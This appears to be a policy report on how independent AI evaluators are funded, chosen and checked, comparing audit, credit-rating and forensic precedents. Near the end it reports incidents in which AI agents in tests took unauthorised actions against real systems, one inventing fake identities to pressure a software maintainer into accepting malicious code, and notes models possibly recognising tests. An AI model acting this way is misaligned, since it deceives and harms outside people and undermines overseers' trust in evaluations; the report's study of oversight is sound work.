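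- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings closely.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit in 29% of cases. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better firms.

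Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, though capping the extreme readings from a few plants reduces that figure to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

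Assigning the auditors removed most of what they stood to lose by reporting honestly, and the repeat readings made dishonesty easier to detect. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might weaken after two years, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

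The results support the general case for separating evaluators from the companies they judge, but doing so could have a much smaller effect in frontier AI. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment, whereas two careful experts may disagree about whether a model would deceive its overseers. In the first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms that could replace one another, but few organisations can test AI models for deception or biological risks. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, so assignments might have to last several years. There may also be less dishonesty to remove, as METR, for one, has publicly disagreed with companies whose cooperation it needs.

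New York City's hiring audits would be a closer match, because they cover many employers and produce a number that a second auditor can recalculate. The city could randomly assign auditors to half the employers that submit audits, pay those auditors from a common pool, and have someone else recalculate a fifth of the results from the original data. This would show whether employers' choice of auditor affects the bias figures they publish. The trial need not be very expensive. The Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on pollution control, and its benefits were tentatively estimated at $7,300.

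### When the client can shop around

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the standard example of a failure under issuer-pays, in which the party being judged chooses and pays its judge. Banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top grades, investors relied on those grades, and the securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

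Some of the agencies' mistakes were not honest errors. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. A general failure to foresee the housing crash wouldn't explain that pattern.

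This history suggests that licensing AI evaluators may not be enough, because the US government had officially designated the rating agencies. Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, and the threat of losing a licence increases *L*, but companies can still look for the most lenient licensed evaluator.

Auditors face more pressure to please a client that also buys other services from them. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Arthur Andersen therefore risked losing more than the audit fee if it upset Enron, and it also audited work it had helped to design. American law now restricts what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues similarly propose barring IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they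 evaluate.

### How leading evaluators pay their way

METR relies on donations. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropic donors. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. It also has a small contract with the EU AI Office and counts the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but they give it "significant free tokens" to use their models. According to METR's *Why donate?*, the organisation also can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

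The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by Miles Brundage, has a slightly looser rule than METR's. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts computing credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million by January 2026. Some of this came from AI companies' employees, according to The Decoder. METR's rule seems safer, because employees often own shares in their company.

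Donations and contract work fund Epoch AI. Its *Funders* lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says the institute looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. But the shares also give it a financial interest in the industry it measures, which METR avoids by refusing the companies' money.

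FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, charges frontier companies for its work. Its *We are committed to transparency* explains that the fees avoid subsidising private companies, and that nonprofits and public bodies get a discount. This reasoning is a fair criticism of donor-funded testing, because when donors pay METR to check a company's safety claims, they cover a cost that the company could easily afford.

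Computing credits are less worrying than cash because an evaluator can use them only to run the models. But an evaluator can still come to depend on them for its research. Donors can pay for computing instead, as the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving did in July 2026 when it gave Epoch AI $600,000. An evaluator that keeps using credits could publish their value each year so that readers can judge how much it would lose if a company withdrew them.

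Credits also cover only part of the cost. In August 2026, AVERI tested one of Google's models inside secure hardware that hid the questions from Google and the model's internals from AVERI. According to MINT Research, the security added less than 5% to the cost of computing, and the main expense was staff time for legal agreements and code review. AVERI took no payment for this work, so its donors covered its staff costs.

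Donors can also have too much influence. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI about $48 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. A donor with no AI product to sell has less reason to want favourable results, but its interests still affect what evaluators study. For example, a donor worried mainly about catastrophes might never pay for a study of hiring software.

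### Who pays and who chooses

The table compares the main ways of paying for measurement, including several from outside AI.

| Source of money | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company contracts | The company under evaluation | The same company | Honest evaluators lose future work |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors, though companies control access | A few donors set the priorities |
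| Taxes | The public | The government | Budget cuts and political pressure |
| Insurance | Insurers, who recover the cost through premiums | Insurers | Nobody measures harms that lead to no claims |
| User fees, as at the US drug regulator | Companies that want approval | The regulator's own staff do the review | The regulator comes to depend on the fees |
| Compulsory levy, as for the US audit regulator | Public companies and securities dealers | Companies still choose their own auditors | The levy pays for oversight of auditors, not for audits |
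| Company trust, as for Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | The trust holds the members' contracts | Meta decides whether to add money |
| Joint funding, as at the Health Effects Institute | The US government and carmakers | Committees separate from the funders | Either funder may withdraw |

The two American regulators in the table are only partial precedents. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the regulator's review of their clinical trials, but they still run the trials themselves. A similar system for AI would improve the checking of companies' own tests but wouldn't necessarily produce independent ones. The audit regulator's levy shows that the law can make companies pay for oversight, and the regulator can take legal action against those that don't. But companies still hire their auditors directly, which is the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment changed. In 2013 Duflo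 and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market where auditors were hired any other way.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a firm by an independent "skilled person", appoint the reviewer itself, and make the firm pay. Brundage has suggested a similar rule for AI, under which "auditees can pay but not select". This would address most of the problem with auditees paying, because who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays.

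Insurers have good reason to want accurate findings, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that insurers charge less to companies that undergo credible assessments. But one faulty model could harm customers around the world at once, which makes AI harder to insure than cars. The approach also depends on laws that make companies liable for the damage. An applicant who never learns that a model wrongly rejected them will not make a claim, so an insurer has little reason to pay to find out how often this happens.

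Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, shows how far a company can protect the independence of a reviewer it funds. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust that it can't revoke. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before one ends. These rules protect members from dismissal over an unwelcome decision. But the board needs Meta to top up the trust, so it could lose future funding by displeasing the company.

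The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, is the most relevant model for funding research on AI's effects on people. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, and both are independent of the funders and of each other. A similar institute could study AI's effects on jobs or elections, but funding alone wouldn't guarantee access to the usage records it would need.

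### A compulsory pooled fund

The common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would be compulsory. They argue that companies profit from their products and know the most about the risks, but may spend too little on measuring those risks. A law would therefore require frontier companies to pay in advance, and other businesses that use AI would join later. Fees would depend on the number of models, how much they change, and how hard they are to assess.

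An administrator would collect the money, choose the evaluators and pay them. It would be part of the body that licenses IVOs but have its own governance, with no seats for IVOs or AI companies. A public authority would approve the administrator's fees and budget, and an outside auditor would check its accounts every year.

The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

| Account | What it pays for |
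|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned evaluations and monitoring |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incident investigations and checks on repairs |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable methods, and grants that help new evaluators start |
| Public reporting | Publishing combined findings |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals, and reviews of performance |

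Suppose a new model needs a cybersecurity evaluation. Three IVOs submit test plans, priced at $250,000, $300,000 and $400,000. A committee first checks their skills, security and conflicts of interest, and rejects the cheapest because it couldn't protect the model from theft. The committee then compares the prices of the other two. The AI company may object if an IVO has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.

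The IVO would receive its money in stages, for example after collecting data and after delivering its report. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't reward favorable ones. The IVO also wouldn't earn more for finding more faults, because that could encourage it to exaggerate.

This design would remove most of the financial pressure from the companies, but evaluators would depend heavily on the administrator instead. If the fund became the only large buyer of evaluations, an IVO that the administrator stopped choosing might have to close. Fixed terms for committee members and published rules for assignments would reduce that risk. Money from other sources would reduce it further, so the fund should not replace philanthropy completely.

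The fund also wouldn't give evaluators access. A company could cooperate quickly with a friendly IVO and delay a demanding one, even if it chose neither, so the law would need to require equal access as well as payment. The protected reserve could fund repeat tests on a random share of evaluations, which would bring the system closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

Koivula and Tlaie suggested a simpler pooled fund in 2025. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this contribution at $10 million to $50 million a year. A company that spent $142 billion would pay $71 million, as much as METR raised from all its donors in six months. But a company that rents computing power might owe much less than one that builds data centres, so research spending or revenue might be a fairer basis for contributions.

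Their fund would start with voluntary contributions through the companies' Frontier Model Forum, which would be quicker than waiting for a law. An independent nonprofit would choose the evaluators. But a company unhappy with the findings could stop contributing, just as it can stop paying under an ordinary contract, so a compulsory fund gives stronger protection.

Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend a payment model yet because there is so little evidence about the alternatives. That is a reasonable basis for caution about the details of a fund, such as how to set fees, but a weaker reason to let companies keep choosing their evaluators, given what happened with credit ratings and in Gujarat. According to MINT Research, Brundage himself is most confident that an explicit policy would be better than relying on the audited companies' money by default.

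### The burden on small firms

A common objection to compulsory payments is that large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. A $500,000 evaluation costs 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 10% for one that earns $5 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that some startups might abandon a product because they couldn't manage even a basic audit.

This is a strong objection to a flat fee, but not to one set as a percentage of spending. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate, a startup that spent $10 million on AI equipment would owe $5,000. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as Illinois did by limiting its audit requirement to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

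Companies that are exempt from paying could still be evaluated. A small company might build a specialised biological model that is dangerous even though it performs poorly on general tests. A pooled fund could use large companies' fees to evaluate that model, which would be impossible if every company paid only for its own audit. Large companies might object to paying for checks on their competitors, but the public has an interest in identifying dangerous models regardless of who built them.

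The startup would still have to spend staff time answering questions and preparing records. The administrator could limit this by starting with a short review and asking for more only if it found a serious risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, though the regulators would sometimes exempt a company that they shouldn't.

### Measurements with no single company to bill

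Levies suit evaluations of particular systems much better than studies of society as a whole. If youth employment falls, several companies' models may have contributed, along with interest rates and trade policy, so charging any one company for the study would be unfair. Some of the models may also be free to download, from developers that earn little or nothing from their use.

Kalkar and colleagues' five accounts reflect this difference. They cover the cost of verifying AI systems and improving verification methods, but not large surveys of workers or voters. A government that adopted the fund and cut its statistics budget could know more about individual models but less about their combined effects.

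General taxation is the natural way to fund employment statistics, because they are a public good and need steady funding for decades. Revenue from a levy on AI spending would fall if the industry shrank, even if AI's effects on workers continued. However, politicians can also cut a statistics budget, as the uneven funding of public AI institutes shows.

AI companies could still contribute. If a statistical agency linked their usage data to payroll records, taxes would pay for the payroll data and the analysis, because these have many other uses. The companies would pay to prepare their own usage records, and a levy could cover the secure computers researchers use to study those records. As at the Health Effects Institute, neither group of funders would choose the researchers or approve the results.

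## Who checks the evaluators?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded, yet in July 2026 a model acted against a real software project during one of its tests. Evaluators who don't depend on a company's money can still lack skill, use a method that doesn't work, have personal ties to the company or share its assumptions. Other professions have tried remedies for most of these problems.

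### Testing the testers

A proficiency test gives evaluators cases whose answers the organiser already knows. For example, a forensic laboratory might receive fingerprints from known people, report which ones match, and get a score. Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to take similar tests, and to show that they can recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion.

For AI, the organiser could train a model to have a particular fault and see whether evaluators find it. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. Evaluators who fail such a test may therefore be competent but have too little access.

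A short test can't reliably identify a weak evaluator. An evaluator who misses 20% of faults has about a 33% chance of finding all the faults in a test with five (0.8⁵), but only about a 1% chance in a test with 20. Training 20 faulty models would be expensive, so evaluators would probably have to share them, and the organiser would have to keep the answers secret.

People may also take more care when they know they are being tested. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping some test cases into evaluators' routine work, where feasible. Easy tests are another risk, and the head of one American company that supplies forensic tests has said laboratories prefer them. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of organisations that run proficiency tests.

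Kalkar and colleagues also propose a professional certificate for evaluators, which could be based on an existing one for AI governance professionals. They suggest periodic renewal and cite a certificate for privacy specialists that must be renewed every two years. Two years may be too long when leading AI companies release models about every two months. The certificate should also specify what its holder can evaluate. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that evaluations let AI experts pass as experts in the fields they test, which range from child safety to election misinformation.

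### Methods that may not work

Even a competent evaluator will get wrong answers from a bad method. American courts accepted bite-mark comparison for decades before a council of scientists advising the president reviewed it in 2016, along with other forensic methods. The council looked for studies in which examiners judged samples of known origin, because these show how often a method gives wrong answers. It concluded that bite-mark comparison fell far short of scientific standards. Fingerprint comparison passed, but the council warned that false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 cases based on one study, or 1 in 18 based on another.

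A similar review of AI evaluations could check whether a model's score on a deception test predicts how often the model deceives people in ordinary use. Researchers would need the companies' usage logs to compare the scores of several older models with what those models later did.

Until someone does such reviews, evaluators should say when they have no reliable method, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend. A commercial evaluator has little reason to admit this, because it may lose the client, so disclosure probably needs to be a formal duty. Readers also need the warning because companies and governments often describe evaluations as if they were technical standards, as Abdu and Jacobs point out. A standard normally requires experts to agree on a procedure and a recognised body to approve it, and many AI benchmarks have had neither the agreement nor the approval.

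### Personal ties

Recusal means that evaluators step aside from cases where they have a personal interest. Kalkar and colleagues support a rule that nobody should evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it.

A rule that covered only shares would miss some important ties. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to the AI safety official Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This is a reasonable reply, since nobody can step aside over an appointment that hasn't happened yet. But a rule covering only shares might not require the investigator to step aside from the next OpenAI case. American rules for financial auditors cover a spouse's seat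 on the client's board as well as shares.

People also move between companies and evaluators. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and the AI Security Institute says its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They bring knowledge that few outsiders have, but they may have to judge their own work or that of close friends. American financial auditors can't help audit a client's accounts for any period when they worked for that client. An equivalent rule for AI would bar people from evaluating models they helped build. Movement in the other direction is harder to control, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at an AI company may be lenient long before applying. A waiting period like the one Brundage and colleagues propose would help, though it might discourage some skilled people from becoming evaluators.

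The proposed ban on evaluators selling advice to the companies they evaluate would prevent them from judging fixes they had been paid to design. It would matter most for consulting firms such as Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators.

### A shared outlook

According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluators as too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has devoted much of its money and attention to catastrophic risks from AI. METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier companies. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

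The Center for Democracy and Technology's objection is about how evaluators think, so the reply about funding doesn't address it. In a passage that Kalkar and colleagues quote, the center describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff, who often hold similar views of AI's risks. It fears this could create an ideological "monoculture".

A shared outlook may affect which harms evaluators study more than how severely they judge them. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may look harder for warning signs than a neutral person would, but never think to check whether a hiring model rejects disabled applicants. The critics have interests too. The White House, for example, prefers that the industry police itself.

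Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to keep their opinions from deciding the findings. They don't ask evaluators to have no opinions, which no rule could require. They also want evaluation teams to include people who know the setting where the AI is used. For a hiring model, the team might include a recruiter and a disability rights advocate. Funders could also support evaluators who disagree about which risks matter.

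### How the American audit regulator inspects auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Each year it inspects every firm with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors mostly choose audits where errors seem likely or would do the most damage, plus some at random. They examine selected parts of each audit file without repeating the whole audit.

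In the most serious deficiencies, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the client's accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors found such deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. The rates for all audits are probably lower, because inspectors look for risky audits to review.

The PCAOB can fine firms and bar individuals from auditing listed companies. In April 2024 it imposed what was then its largest fine, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm, where hundreds of staff had shared answers to internal training exams. AI evaluators could cheat on a certification exam in the same way.

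There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. Some countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries may also have differed in other ways, but the findings suggest that auditors work more carefully when someone may check their files.

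Inspection has not solved the problem, however, since the 39% rate came more than twenty years after inspections began. Firms can also cheat on inspections. In 2019 KPMG's American firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits inspectors planned to review. Some of the information came from people who had left the PCAOB to work for KPMG. An AI inspectorate would therefore need rules about the jobs its staff take after they leave.

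Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar inspectorate for AI evaluators. It would review randomly selected cases, high-stakes cases and those that had prompted credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated deficiencies would be barred from taking new work. This ban might be hard to use while so few evaluators exist, because suspending one could leave nobody qualified to test for a particular danger.

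### What exists for AI

AI has general standards to borrow, but few institutions that check evaluators' work.

| Type of check | Example outside AI | State for AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency tests | Forensic laboratories | General standard for organisers, but no established scheme |
| Certification of individuals | Privacy specialists | No agreed criteria or certifying body |
| Review of methods | Forensic science | Shared guidance, but no formal system of reviews |
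| Standards for auditing bodies | Many industries | ISO/IEC 42006, for audits of AI management systems |
| Inspection of completed work | PCAOB | No equivalent |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies' AI management systems. A management system is the policies and procedures a company uses to control its AI, such as rules on who must approve a release. A certificate can show that a company has these procedures and follows them, but not that, for example, its hiring model is fair.

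Public institutes have begun to agree on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance document from a ten-member international network that includes Britain and the United States. The announcement appeared on 23 July 2026, two days before models began misbehaving in AISI's own test. This guidance helps careful evaluators, but nobody checks whether they follow it. State licensing may eventually provide some of those checks.

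### The July 2026 test

UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge with seven models and deliberately left internet access on. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who maintained it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

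The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers and stopped every run within an hour. AISI accepted part of the blame. A mistake in some runs had made the task look impossible within its intended limits. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved, and had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people.

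An inspector might have caught some of these faults by asking why each test needed internet access. But according to UK AISI, these settings were common in the field, so an inspector with the same background might have approved them.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI found evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concluded that its approach was safe and acceptable. In simulated replays, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and the model continued the attack in every sample. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

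Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues think recognition may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. The training explanation is more reassuring and more flattering to Anthropic, so an outside analysis is useful.

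Neither organisation was neutral, since AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model. They also discussed their findings with each other during the work. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, but METR has a team inside Anthropic, and AISI is one of its supporters. It may be hard to find a qualified reviewer with no ties to AISI or Anthropic.

Private evaluators have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by one evaluation partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth case. It found that set while preparing files for METR, so the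 prospect of outside review helped before METR finished its investigation.

### Where checking can stop

If METR reviews AISI, it's reasonable to ask who reviews METR, and then who reviews that reviewer. Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this, especially if they all use the same methods. Suppose an evaluator misses 20 of a model's 100 faults. A second evaluator that is equally good and makes independent mistakes would miss only about 4 of those 20. But if the method both evaluators use can't detect 15 of the 20, repeating the test won't find those 15.

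Publication lets people with other methods look for what the first evaluator missed. For example, a LessWrong essay reported a rerun of the Washington Post's test of political bias and showed how much the result depended on the word limit and the choice of questions. Evaluators can't publish everything about a test for biological weapons, but they can give the full record to a second vetted team.

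Rival evaluators have a stronger motive to find mistakes than colleagues do. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models, according to Curi. A competitor would search hard for faults, but it might exaggerate them or learn trade secrets. Rivalry between evaluators with no AI product to sell seems safer, provided they don't all depend on the same company for access.

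Another check is worth funding only as long as it finds errors that earlier checks missed. An oversight body could have a second team repeat a random tenth of evaluations, using methods that team chooses. It could increase that share if the two teams often disagreed on serious faults, and reduce it if they rarely did.
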